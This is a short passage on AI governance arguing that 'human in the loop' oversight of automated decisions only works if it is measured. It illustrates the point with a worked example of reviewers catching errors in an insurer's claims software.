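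The human-centred response works only if someone checks that human oversight is effective. Sánchez observes that an organisation can meet a "human in the loop" requirement by having someone sign off recommendations without examining them. He argues that oversight is more likely to be meaningful if organisations measure it. An employer that relies on a reviewer should therefore state what share of errors it expects her to catch, then check whether she does.

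Suppose the insurer's software makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 claims and the insurer can tolerate 500. The insurer's reviewers must catch at least 75% of the errors without adding new ones. If tests on old claims show that they catch 20%, about 1,600 errors will get through, and the insurer should not use the software for those decisions until it has improved either the software or the review.
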